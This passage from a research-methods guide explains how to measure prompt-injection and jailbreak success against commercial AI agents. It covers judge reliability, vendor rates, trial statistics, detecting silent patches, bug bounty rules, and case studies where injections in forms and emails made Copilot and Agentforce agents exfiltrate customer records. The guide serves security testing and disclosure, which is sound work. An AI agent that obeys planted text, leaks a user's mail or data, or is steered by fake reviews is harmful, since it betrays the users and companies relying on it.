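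### Using an AI model as the judge

When a study has thousands of answers to label, researchers often use another language model to label them quickly. Zendel and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B. To check the labels, a person relabeled 100 answers without seeing the model's labels. The person's labels for whether the attack had succeeded matched the model's on 90% of those answers.

Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, because two judges who both label most answers the same way will often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

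κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.742 for success, which, with 90% observed agreement, implies that chance alone would have produced about 61%. Kappa was only 0.479 for why the model had made its choice. The study's success rates are therefore more reliable than its labels for the models' reasoning.

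Owiredu-Ashley had three models judge every response on a five-point scale from flat refusal to full compliance. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, and all three judges scored each of those at 4 or 5. They disagreed mostly about whether a refusal was flat or merely polite, which doesn't change the count of jailbreaks but would affect a study that reported average scores. The judges were also the three models under attack, so each one graded its own responses. The study had only one conversation for each combination of model and task, which was too few to show whether the judges favored their own responses.

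Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with a person, because two models may make the same mistakes. Dingeto and Leeney used Claude Haiku 4.5 as their judge and had GPT-5.4 relabel 178 attempts. The two models agreed on whether any harm had occurred in 92.1% of the attempts (kappa = 0.842). In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 labeled harm where Haiku had not, so Haiku's labels probably didn't inflate the reported rates, though both models could have missed the same attacks.

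Hofer and colleagues could compare their judge, GPT-5-mini, with a more reliable measure, because AgentDojo checks the state of the simulated office after each run, for example whether the email was sent. The judge never missed a successful attack, but it also counted many failed attacks as successes. Against Qwen3-4B, 52.3% of the attacks it labeled successful had worked, compared with only 29.4% against GPT-5.

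The judge's overall accuracy against GPT-5 was 85.9%, but a researcher relying on it would have reported a success rate of 20% when the true rate was about 6%. These rates follow from the judge's precision of 29.4% and the fact that all its errors were false alarms, which therefore made up 14.1% of the cases. For Qwen3-4B, the same calculation gives a reported rate of 98% and a true rate of 51%.

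The judge made these errors because it scored the agent's first response. It counted an attack as successful when the agent said it would send the email but then failed to do so. Hofer and colleagues used these scores only to guide their search for better attacks, and took their published rates from AgentDojo's checks. A judge is more reliable for jailbreaks, where the forbidden text is either in the answer or not. For actions, researchers should check the account and use a judge only for what they can't verify there.

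### Simulated services and vendors' figures

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish injection rates in their system cards. Most are far below the rates that Dingeto and Leeney found with simulated services.

| System under attack | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models with imitation workplace services, no filter | Scenarios with at least partial success in up to five attempts | 32% to 81% |
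| GPT-5.6, three versions, in OpenAI's test environments | Successful attempts at indirect injection | 2.9% to 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's injection test | Success after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent | Success across 129 test scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen, with safeguards | Success by the 200th attempt | 57.1% |

The OpenAI figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which notes that they don't give the probability of a breach in real use. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time, so quoting that figure for a browser agent would make it look far safer than the indirect tests suggest. The Decoder reported the Opus 5 figures. The previous model, Opus 4.8, had a rate of 5.5% on the Gray Swan test.

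The vendors' safeguards may not account for the difference between 81% and 2%, because the tests also differ in almost every other respect. Dingeto and Leeney began with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept the 215 that had at least partly succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5. They describe the resulting rates as upper bounds and put more weight on the ranking of the models than on the rates themselves. They also tested older models than Opus 5 and counted partial successes.

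Selecting the scenarios this way also affects part of the ranking. Haiku's rate was 79.5%, against 32.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Dingeto and Leeney attribute the gap to differences in safety training. But every scenario was included because Haiku had already failed it at least once, and none was chosen because Sonnet had failed it. Sonnet may well be more resistant, since it also did much better than the OpenAI and Google models, which weren't used to select scenarios either, but the size of its lead over Haiku is much less certain.

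The vendors' numbers also have weaknesses, because vendors choose most of the scenarios and can train against similar attacks. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is impressive, but even if those scenarios were a random sample of a larger group, the true success rate for that group could still be about 2%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings, and the same caution applies to injection tests.

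The best way to measure what safeguards contribute is to run the same attacks with and without them, which vendors are best placed to do. A chart Anthropic published for its browser extension compares the model alone, with the old safeguards and with improved ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, states which of the two each test used. It also has separate sections on injection in coding, computer use and browser use, which is important because the results can differ greatly between them. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment.

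All the rates in the table count only cases where the agent has already received the attack, so they leave out how often agents retrieve such content. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight pages per million in the Common Crawl archive, and multiplying that by OpenAI's highest rate gives about three successful attacks for every ten million pages read. But this estimate is another product of averages, and most injections on the open web are pranks or attempts to deter bots. A serious attacker would choose a page that many agents read, or email the text directly to a victim.

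## Repeating a result when the product changes without notice

Every success rate in the last section describes a product as it was when tested. The vendor can change the product at any time, usually without telling outsiders.

A result is repeatable if the same team runs the same test again and gets about the same answer. It is reproducible if another team can get it from the first team's materials, such as the poisoned page, the user's request and the rule for counting a success. It is persistent if it still holds on a later version of the product.

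A team might reproduce its result every day for a week while a team in another country cannot, because the vendor has not released the mail tool there. Or both teams might reproduce the result in June and fail in September because the vendor has fixed the flaw. The June finding remains good evidence that the vendor released a vulnerable product, but a customer deciding in September whether to connect a mailbox needs a newer test.

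### How much chance can explain

Agents don't behave the same way every time, so even an unchanged product gives different counts on different days. Browser-agent trials by Zendel and colleagues give an idea of how much this matters. The team put a page of reviews on its own domain and asked four commercial agents for a recommendation, 20 times for each of two attacks. One attack used planted reviews describing a safety problem at rival companies that the team had made up, and the other was a conventional injection.

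| Browser agent | Chose the attacker's company after an invented safety warning | Chose it after a conventional injection | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | below 0.001 |
| Perplexity's Comet | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 | below 0.001 |
| OpenAI's Codex browser | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.11 |
| Brave's assistant | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 |

The p-value, calculated here with Fisher's exact test, is the probability of a gap at least this wide if the two attacks were equally effective against that agent. The 40 Codex trials produced four successes. Under that assumption, the probability that all four would fall in the first group of 20 is (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or 5.3%. All four falling in the second group would be equally extreme and equally likely, so the p-value is 10.6%.

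Researchers conventionally want a p-value below 5% before calling a difference real. Zendel and colleagues write that the invented warning outperformed the injection on three of the four agents. The evidence is very strong for Edge and Comet but weak for Codex.

It is especially easy to read too much into a count of zero. If an attack's true success rate is *r*, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *r*)²⁰. This drops to 2.5%, the usual cutoff at each end of a 95% interval, when *r* is about 17%. So although the conventional injection failed in all 20 trials on Comet, its true success rate could still be as high as about one in six.

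Low rates matter because attackers get more than one try. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The same calculation applies if 100 customers' agents each open the poisoned page once. A team that tested this attack 20 times would have an 82% chance of seeing no successes, and might well call the product safe. A success rate of only 0.4% per attempt would be enough to produce the 57.1% rate that attackers reached against Claude Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts, if the attempts were independent and equally difficult.

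Repeated attempts often aren't independent. If a filter always blocks a certain text, sending it 100 times achieves nothing, while an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts. The trials on the browser agents also used a single page of reviews, so they measure how consistently each agent responds to that page, and the results may differ for other pages.

Researchers can mistake the effect of their own selection for a change in the product. Suppose a team writes ten versions of an injection, each of which succeeds 45% of the time, and tries each version 20 times. The best one will usually succeed 12 or more times by luck. If the team drops the others and retests the winner 20 times a month later, it should expect about nine successes, even if the vendor has changed nothing. To avoid this, the team can immediately rerun the chosen version on fresh trials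 and use the second count as its baseline.

### What can change behind the interface

The vendor can replace the model, adjust its training, or edit the hidden instructions. Zendel and colleagues found in the laboratory that adding a single instruction can make a large difference. The vendor can also update a filter to recognize a new phrase, remove a tool, or require approval before the agent uses one.

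A vendor may stage the rollout of any of these changes, starting with a small share of customers, so two researchers can be using different products under the same name at the same time. It may also limit a single account after suspicious activity without telling its owner. Other changes do not come from the vendor. The agent may retain information from an earlier trial, or a search engine may move the poisoned page down its results.

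Developers who use a model directly can often request a snapshot, which is a named version that doesn't change. This makes component tests much easier to repeat than product tests. But the vendor can still change the filters it runs around the model, and vendors eventually retire old snapshots.

Zendel and colleagues accessed five of their six laboratory models between March and May 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies hosting the models. They ran the sixth, a small DeepSeek model, on their own equipment. Another team can download that model and run it in ten years, but nobody outside the four companies can restore the browser agents to the versions tested.

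### Telling a patch from other explanations

A silent patch is a change that affects an attack and that the vendor does not announce. Suppose the kettle agent forwards an invented message to the researcher's second mailbox in 12 of 20 trials in June and in 6 of 20 in July. The success rate has halved, but this is weak evidence of a silent patch because the p-value is about 0.11, so luck is still a reasonable explanation. With counts of 120 of 200 and 60 of 200, the p-value would be far below one in a million.

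With 20 trials on each date, the researcher would detect a real fall from 60% to 30% only about one time in three, compared with about four times in five with 50 trials. Fifty is a sensible compromise on a live product, where every extra trial adds to the risk of an accident.

Even 400 trials can establish only that something changed. To find out what, the researcher needs other measurements from the same days.

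Control tasks are ordinary jobs with a known right answer, such as finding the cheapest of five kettles. If the agent's results on control tasks shift when the attack weakens, the vendor has probably made a general update. At least one control should use the same tool as the attack. For example, the researcher can openly ask the agent to forward a message. If the agent now requires approval first, the vendor has changed the mail tool for ordinary requests too. This change may protect customers, but the model could still be following planted text as readily as before.

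The researcher should run attacks and controls in random order within each session. If the vendor updates the product during a session, the update affects both. Mixing the order also helps when comparing two attacks, because if one ran on Monday and the other on Thursday, a change to the product on Tuesday could explain a difference in their results.

Testing from several accounts helps reveal bans and staged rollouts. Ideally, the researcher opens them all before the first test and uses one only for control tasks until the retest. If the attack then works on that account but fails on the others, the vendor may have restricted the others without fixing the product. The researcher should report each account's results separately. If an attack succeeds in 20 of 20 trials on two accounts and in none on a third, the pooled rate of 67% does not reflect the result on any of them. However, a vendor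 may see the use of several accounts as an attempt to evade its controls, and opening a new one after a ban can weaken the researcher's legal position.

Rewording the attack is the best way to find out how broad a patch is. Before contacting the vendor, the researcher could write 20 versions of the injection, check that they work on a replica, and pick ten at random to try on the product. The other ten stay unused until the retest. Because the split was random, the two sets should have been about equally effective at first. If the used versions fail in the retest and the unused ones succeed, the vendor has probably blocked particular phrases.

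The vendor could use the versions the researcher holds back to build a better fix. The researcher should therefore explain the general weakness in the first report, retest soon after the vendor responds, and then send those versions.

| Explanation | Used versions of the attack | Fresh versions | Control tasks | Account kept for controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor blocked certain phrases | Mostly fail | Still work | Unchanged | Matches the others |
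| The vendor built a broader defense | Mostly fail | Mostly fail | Unchanged | Matches the others |
| The vendor updated the model generally | Change in either direction | Change in a similar way | Also change | Matches the others |
| The vendor restricted an account | Fail on that account | Fail on that account | May fail there too | Attack still works |
| A rollout has reached some customers | Differ between accounts | Differ between accounts | May differ too | May match either group |
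| Chance | Return to the old rate with more trials | No pattern | Unchanged | No pattern |

Real results will seldom match a single row. A vendor might release a new model and a new filter on the same day, and an outsider would struggle to separate their effects. A staged rollout can occasionally help, because the old and new versions both run for a few days and the researcher can attack them side by side.

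### Watching for changes between tests

A researcher can also look for changes without sending any attacks. At regular intervals, they ask the service the same harmless questions, repeating each one many times, and test statistically whether the mix of answers has changed. Longer answers, more frequent refusals or a new preference between two equally good words could be signs of a different model.

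Frequent checks produce false alarms. A team that runs one test a week with the usual 5% significance threshold has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the vendor changes nothing. A threshold of 0.1% reduces this to about 5%, but the team then needs more answers each week to notice a real change.

Checking for product changes with harmless questions works better on a bare model than on a browser agent, whose answers also depend on live web pages, the date and the user's history. Harmless questions also can't reveal a new filter that reacts only to attacks. Changed answers can indicate that a retest is due, but the researcher still has to run the attack again.

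### Papers that leave out the version

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examined how often security researchers identify the model they used, and how much the version matters. It reviewed 72 papers on language models and security that eight leading conferences published in 2023 and 2024, checking for nine pitfalls, including testing a model on data it may have seen in training and applying findings about one model to others. Every paper had at least one. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the cases in which the reviewers found a pitfall present or likely.

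Failing to identify the model precisely was the most common pitfall. It affected 53 papers throughout and nine more in part, and none of the 62 discussed it. These counts depend on judgment, and agreement between the reviewers was moderate (an average kappa of 0.55). The papers are also at least two years old, so habits may have improved.

The team then measured how much results can differ between versions of the same model. It gave models a secret key, told them to keep it confidential, and made about 1,000 attempts on each to extract it, using 16 types of attack. The attempts succeeded 4.63% of the time against the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% of the time against the January 2024 snapshot. A researcher who identified the model only as "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have published either number. The newer snapshot was also more vulnerable, so a retest on a later version can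 make a product look worse even if the attacks haven't improved.

The gaps between snapshots of other models were smaller, and some may be due to chance. Two GPT-4 snapshots had rates of 9.56% and 8.05%. With 1,000 attempts on each, a gap at least that wide would appear nearly one time in four even if the snapshots were equally resistant.

Evertz and colleagues also ran open models at lower numerical precision, which requires less computing. In one distributor's versions of CodeLlama, attacks succeeded 18.2% of the time at full precision and 69.5% at the lowest. For Llama 2 from the same distributor, the rate fell from 6.1% to 1.6%. A vendor could make a similar change to a hosted model to save money, and an outsider could not assume it made attacks easier or harder.

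Results on an ordinary task also changed a great deal. The team repeated a hate-speech detection study that had identified its model only as GPT-4. One snapshot detected 82% of the hateful posts in the test data, and another detected 41%. Someone who ran this task regularly would have noticed a switch between those two snapshots without sending any attacks.

The same result suggests a risk in using a hosted model as a judge. If the vendor updates the judge, a study's attack success rate can change even if the product under test hasn't. Researchers should keep the original answers so that one version of the judge can label both the old and new answers.

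### Whether the field can measure progress

"Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress" (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ETH Zurich and Anthropic, argues that research on attacks and defenses has moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. In older work on image recognition, the attacker could change each pixel only slightly, success meant a wrong label, and researchers knew the details of the model. In prompt injection, the attacker can write anything, and the target may be a model surrounded by filters that the vendor keeps changing without notice. Researchers then can't confirm that a behavior persists or compare two defenses fairly.

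Rando and colleagues answer several objections. They accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack than older ones, but argue that outsiders can't evaluate defenses well enough to track progress, and that a lower average success rate for attacks is weak evidence about the worst case. In response to the objection that several layers of safeguards may be enough in practice, they agree that such layers have protected users, but warn that complex and secret defenses prevent rigorous testing, and that past restrictions on researchers have contributed to real security failures.

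The argument about measurement doesn't fully support the paper's title, because poor measurement is a reason to doubt claims of progress but isn't evidence that there has been none. A fixed set of attacks can measure some kinds of progress. On Gray Swan's injection test, for example, attacks succeeded less than half as often against Claude Opus 5 as against its predecessor. The point about worst cases is harder to answer, because an attacker needs only one text that works, and it may not resemble anything in the test.

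They also recommend that authors state whether a paper is meant to expose a real-world vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. This distinction is useful for testers of live products. A report that an agent leaked mail in June can help customers and the vendor even if nobody can reproduce the leak in September. But a claim that one defense works better than another is of little use unless other teams can run the comparison, so researchers should test it on a snapshot, an open model or a replica.

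### When a flaw is fixed

Capsule Security found that an attacker could put a prompt injection in the comment field of a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing company documents and data. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), an agent built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, could then process the form, collect customer records and email them to the attacker. Capsule blamed the lack of reliable separation between the system's instructions and outside data.

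VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) reports that Capsule found the flaw on November 24, 2025, and that Microsoft patched it on January 15, 2026. The article describes Capsule's demonstration of the original flaw, in which the data was exfiltrated even though Microsoft's safety system had flagged the request as suspicious. It reports no leak after the patch, although the headline could suggest one.

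A week after the patch, Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2026-21520, an entry in the public catalog of known software vulnerabilities. The entry, Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10 but does not name a fixed version or explain what Microsoft changed. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520 — Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists an official fix and no known exploitation.

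With ordinary software, a researcher could install the old and new versions and attack both. Copilot Studio runs on Microsoft's servers, so outsiders lost access to the old version when Microsoft changed the product. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft says the same about another Copilot flaw.

Suppose a researcher now repeats Capsule's attack 200 times and it always fails. The true success rate for that text, through that form, is probably below 2%. The researcher would also have to try other wordings through the same form before concluding that Microsoft has closed this route. They would have to try other ways in, such as emails and shared documents, and other ways out, such as links and images, before concluding that Microsoft has removed the underlying weakness.

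No number of failed attempts can prove that the weakness is gone. Knowing how the fix works would be much better evidence. For instance, if Microsoft had made it impossible for an agent to email outside addresses after reading text from strangers, no rewording of the attack could get data out by that route.

Microsoft had already fixed a similar flaw on the same platform. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how Zenity, another security company, built a replica of a customer service agent in Copilot Studio and made it email out customer records. Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft in February 2025, and Microsoft issued a fix on April 24. Zenity's injections then stopped working, and its tests suggested that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier to recognize them. Sharbat warned that other wordings would still get through, but gave no example or success rate.

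Seven months later, Capsule found another injection on the platform. This supports Sharbat's general warning, but Zenity's injection had arrived by email and Capsule's came through a form, so the later discovery doesn't prove that the April fix had failed to protect against injections sent by email.

Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce, had a comparable problem. After Noma Labs disclosed a leak in September 2025, Salesforce restricted the web addresses that agents could use. VentureBeat reports that Capsule then extracted customer records by email. According to Claw Times, Salesforce replied that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now required human confirmation by default when agents act through email. The confirmation step is the more important change because it applies however the injection is worded, but it protects customers only if they read what they approve.

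*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on December 3, 2026, describes a more recent case. Microsoft had patched EchoLeak, an injection attack on its workplace assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, in June 2025. Cato AI Labs has since found three more ways to steal data from Copilot by email. The victim doesn't have to open the email, because Copilot retrieves it while answering an ordinary request. The data can leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft patched the three attacks on September 17, November 11 and November 15, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). A researcher who kept retesting only the original EchoLeak text could have seen it fail every time and missed all three new attacks.

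A researcher whose attack fails on a retest can safely write that the attack text stopped working between the dates of the two tests. The researcher needs broader tests or a convincing explanation from the vendor before writing that the vendor has fixed the flaw.

### A minimum record for a paper

Evertz and colleagues ask authors to give the exact model version, how and when they accessed it, the prompt format, the settings and any processing of the output. A test of a whole product needs a longer record, because the researcher can't identify most of its components. At a minimum, the paper or its supporting files should include:

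- the date, time and time zone of every trial, since "June 2026" could cover several versions of the product;
- the country, language and subscription plan, and how old each account was and what the team had used it for;
- the product's version number and any model name it displayed, with the settings for memory, approvals and connected tools;
- the user's request, the planted text and the rule for counting a success, with a private copy of any text too dangerous to publish;
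- raw logs, including full answers, server records and the state of the test accounts after each trial, so that others can correct a judge's mistakes;
- trial counts for every attack and control task, including errors, trials stopped for safety, and versions of the attack that the team tried and dropped;
- the date and result of a retest.

Logs from tests on invented mailboxes are much easier to share because they contain nobody's real messages. The team should still remove its own passwords and account details from them.

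Researchers should retest shortly before publication and include the control tasks. In the kettle case, they would report 12 successes in 20 trials in June and 6 in 20 in July, with the exact dates and the control results for both. They would mention a silent patch only as one possible explanation. If the vendor has closed the researchers' accounts or withdrawn the product, they should state that they could not retest and claim only that the attack worked in June.

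## Bug bounties: which AI failures companies accept and pay for

A vendor may say that an attack isn't a flaw even when a researcher has measured it carefully. A reportable vulnerability is a weakness that a company's published rules invite outsiders to report. The rules are called a vulnerability disclosure policy, or a bug bounty program if the company also pays for reports. Each company writes its own rules, so one may pay thousands of dollars for a weakness that another won't discuss.

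The rules draw on two views of what an AI flaw is. On the security-goal view, a flaw counts if it breaks one of the ordinary goals of computer security: confidentiality (private data stays private), integrity (nobody changes data without permission) or availability (the service keeps running). The flaw counts whether the attacker used a faulty database or a prompt to a language model. On the unsafe-behavior view, a model that produces something dangerous or false has failed, even if the attacker didn't access or change anyone's data.

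### A jailbreak, a false answer and a leaked mailbox

Suppose a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison. A company that takes the security-goal view would not count this as a failure, because the user saw no one else's data and changed nothing outside their own session. A company that takes the unsafe-behavior view would count it as a serious failure, because it built a safeguard to prevent this and other people could get hurt. That company also needs a way to rank harms, since the same trick might only make the chatbot swear.

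Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, illustrate the security-goal view with spell checkers. Nobody expects a spell checker to stop correcting the grammar of an abusive letter. The comparison works for the swearing chatbot but less well for the poison example, because a chatbot may supply knowledge the user lacked, while a spell checker adds nothing to the abuse.

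Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a kettle has a five-year warranty when the warranty lasts only two years. This breaks no security goal. It could count as a failure under the unsafe-behavior view, but chatbots make many such mistakes, and if each one earned a bounty, anyone could make money by asking questions until the chatbot got one wrong.

A false answer is harder to classify if an attacker caused it. When Zhang and colleagues inserted an invented compound into search results, research agents named it in their reports. This was arguably a breach of integrity, even though no data leaked, because an outsider had decided what the user would read. Google's published criteria (2023) could cover such cases, since they excluded incorrect output only where it offered no compelling attack scenario or feasible path to harm.

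An injection that makes an agent forward its user's mail counts on both views, but a company may still decide that the user was responsible. GitHub says its bounty generally excludes injection through content the user chose to give an AI tool, because the user decided to trust that content. This is reasonable when a programmer asks an AI tool to analyze a stranger's code. It is much less convincing when an agent opens incoming bug reports by itself, since nobody decides to trust each one. GitHub does want reports of attacks that bypass a real security control without requiring users to actively trust malicious content. A researcher should therefore show that the agent, not the user, chose the poisoned text.

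### What 264 vendors accepted in 2025

Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They took the companies from lists by the market research firm Gartner and left out businesses that merely put a chatbot on their website. Their data run to August 2025.

The study found no reporting channel at 96 of the 264 companies (36%), not even an email address for security problems. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and another 21 companies gave only a contact address or similar channel. AI flaws were mentioned by 48 companies (18%). Among companies that supply models, 48% mentioned AI and 8% had no channel. Among data science platforms, 68% had no channel, perhaps because these products are harder for outsiders to reach.

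The study sorted the companies into three profiles. It classed 46 as proactive because they told researchers how to report AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, gave detailed guidance. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, added AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, sent AI problems to a separate channel that paid nothing.

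The largest group, 115 companies, accepted reports but had written nothing about AI. That doesn't always mean they would refuse a report about an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, was in this group, but it had patched a flaw that let attackers use prompt injection to run any code.

The team called the remaining 103 companies restrictive. The label is a little misleading, because 96 of them were the companies with no channel, and only seven explicitly refused reports about AI. One of the seven was Tripadvisor, whose December 2018 exclusion was the earliest mention of AI the team found in any policy.

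The policies contained 140 statements about whether a type of AI flaw was in scope, meaning eligible for a report. The table shows the types most relevant to testing products.

| Type of flaw | Statements accepting it | Statements excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
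| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false answers) | 1 | 6 |

Most companies that addressed the question took the security-goal view. They accepted flaws in 29 of the 32 policy statements that described them by the goal they broke, such as access to data, and in 25 of the 50 that described them as problems with what the model generated. The acceptance rate for prompt injection falls in between, probably because the term covers both injections that steal mail and those that only change a chatbot's speaking style.

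These counts are small and come from the minority of companies that had addressed AI at all. Most companies had not published whether they accept jailbreak reports, so three acceptances out of 11 doesn't mean that 27% of AI companies would accept one.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such problems. The database relies on news stories and public submissions, so it overrepresents failures that people notice and may miss others, such as the theft of someone's emails. The mismatch is probably real, but nobody can say from these data how large it is.

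Thirty-three programs published what they would pay for AI flaws. Twenty used the same prices as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for its most serious conventional one.

### Why companies turn reports away

Companies most often excluded a flaw because it had too little demonstrated impact, a reason eight of them gave. Seven said the behavior was expected, five said researchers couldn't reproduce it reliably, four said the risk was low enough to accept, and two said they had no way to patch it.

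Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* give the best account of "expected behavior". They describe abuse risks as "often inherent to product features", a phrase Piao and colleagues used for their title. A mail agent has to be able to send mail, so the company can only make that ability harder to misuse. This is true, but a company that applied it loosely could excuse almost anything. Forwarding mail is a feature of the agent, but that doesn't excuse forwarding it because of an instruction in a product review.

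The objection about reproducibility has a practical basis, because someone at the company has to repeat the attack before paying for it or fixing it. For a 95% chance of at least one success, that person needs five attempts if the attack works half the time, 29 if it works one time in ten, and 299 if it works one time in a hundred. A company with hundreds of reports waiting can't spend a day on each.

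An attack that works one time in ten can still do a great deal of damage. If a thousand agents read a poisoned page, about a hundred will follow its instructions. When a flaw is hard to reproduce, a company has reason to ask the researcher for more evidence, such as complete logs of 200 trials, but no good reason to call the flaw harmless.

OpenAI used the argument that there is no direct fix in 2023, when it kept model safety out of its original bounty because such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. A company that blocks one jailbreak will usually face a reworded version soon afterward. But the same is true of prompt injection, which many companies pay for, so the lack of a fix can't fully explain why companies exclude jailbreaks. An injection also has a victim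 other than the attacker, and it leaves evidence that a reviewer can check, such as a forwarded email. Google excluded jailbreaks for a similar reason, that they affect only the user's own session, though it also doubted that anyone could fully prevent them.

### What the newer programs pay for

Two of the largest vendors have changed their rules since Piao and colleagues collected their data. Google opened a separate reward program for AI flaws in October 2025, and OpenAI began paying for some safety problems in March 2026. Researchers can also sell findings to 0DIN, a Mozilla bounty program that covers other companies' AI products.

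| Program | Jailbreak | Injection that leaks mail | Most it pays for the leak, before bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI program | Excluded | Accepted | $15,000 |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Excluded, apart from private campaigns | Accepted if it works at least half the time | $7,500 |
| 0DIN | Accepted under a separate scope for models | Accepted | $5,000 as a "read violation" |

Google pays for AI bugs that have certain effects, including changing a victim's account or data, leaking sensitive information without the user's approval, and manipulating a victim's AI environment in a lasting way, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The top reward of $20,000 is for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini app. Bonuses for novelty and a good report can raise it to $30,000, according to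 TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

SecurityWeek also reported that prompt injections are out of scope. Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* includes one of Google's own examples of a qualifying bug, which seems to contradict this. In the example, an injection summarizes a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Most likely, Google won't pay merely because planted text changed what a model wrote, but will pay if the change leaks data or triggers an action. Google considers a reward program the wrong format for problems with content and asks people to report them inside the product, with details of the model and the context.

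OpenAI's program goes further toward the unsafe-behavior view. OpenAI (2026) offered to accept problems that "pose meaningful abuse and safety risks" even if they aren't security vulnerabilities. Examples include an agent that performs a forbidden action at scale on OpenAI's own website and a model that reveals proprietary information about its reasoning. Other harmful actions by an agent qualify if the researcher can show plausible and material harm.

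The program still excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI gives rude language and easily searchable information as examples of what it won't reward. It may, however, pay for an unlisted flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The 2023 argument about direct fixes therefore remains in a weaker form, as a condition for flaws outside the listed categories.

The rule that an injection must work at least 50% of the time gives researchers a clear target, but the announcement does not set a number of trials. In 20 trials, an attack with a true success rate of 40% would reach ten successes about one time in four, and one with a true rate of 60% would fall short about one time in eight. A researcher whose results are near the threshold should run more trials and report all of them. The rule also excludes some attacks that would worry a customer. Zendel and colleagues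 got OpenAI's Codex browser to choose the attacker's company in 4 of 20 trials, and an attack that stole mail at that rate would not qualify.

ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that researchers must use their own test accounts as victims and must not put real accounts at risk. These rules fit the low-harm test of the kettle agent well. OpenAI also requires researchers who test connections to outside tools to follow the tool providers' terms. Tom Quinn of the technology site Digit reported the $7,500 ceiling.

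0DIN sorts flaws in applications by what the attacker gains. Its *Program Scope* lists rewards of $1,000 to $5,000 for making an application disclose data, $2,500 to $7,500 for making it change data, and $5,000 to $15,000 for making it run commands. Researchers submit attacks that affect only the model's output under a separate scope for models. 0DIN may therefore buy a jailbreak that Google or OpenAI has rejected.

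Mozilla's 0DIN program offers to pay for flaws in applications that Mozilla doesn't own, including Cursor, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Perplexity's Comet and Microsoft's Copilot. That offer doesn't authorize anyone to attack them. A researcher still needs the vendor's permission, or a defensible reason for testing without it.

Anthropic was the most receptive of the large vendors to jailbreaks in 2025. Piao and colleagues quote its policy as actively seeking reports on "model safety concerns" and describe how it had expanded its bounty to cover weaknesses in its models' safeguards. Anthropic was optimistic that safeguards would improve if enough people attacked them. OpenAI's argument about direct fixes supports the opposite policy. Anthropic's approach seems better for the most dangerous material, because a company that can't prevent every jailbreak still benefits from learning which ones defeat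 its strongest safeguards, and it can add a filter without retraining the model.

### Private campaigns and confidentiality

OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks through private campaigns on particular kinds of harm. It has run them on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and researchers apply to join. Piao and colleagues found ten vendors with private programs whose scope only invited researchers could see.

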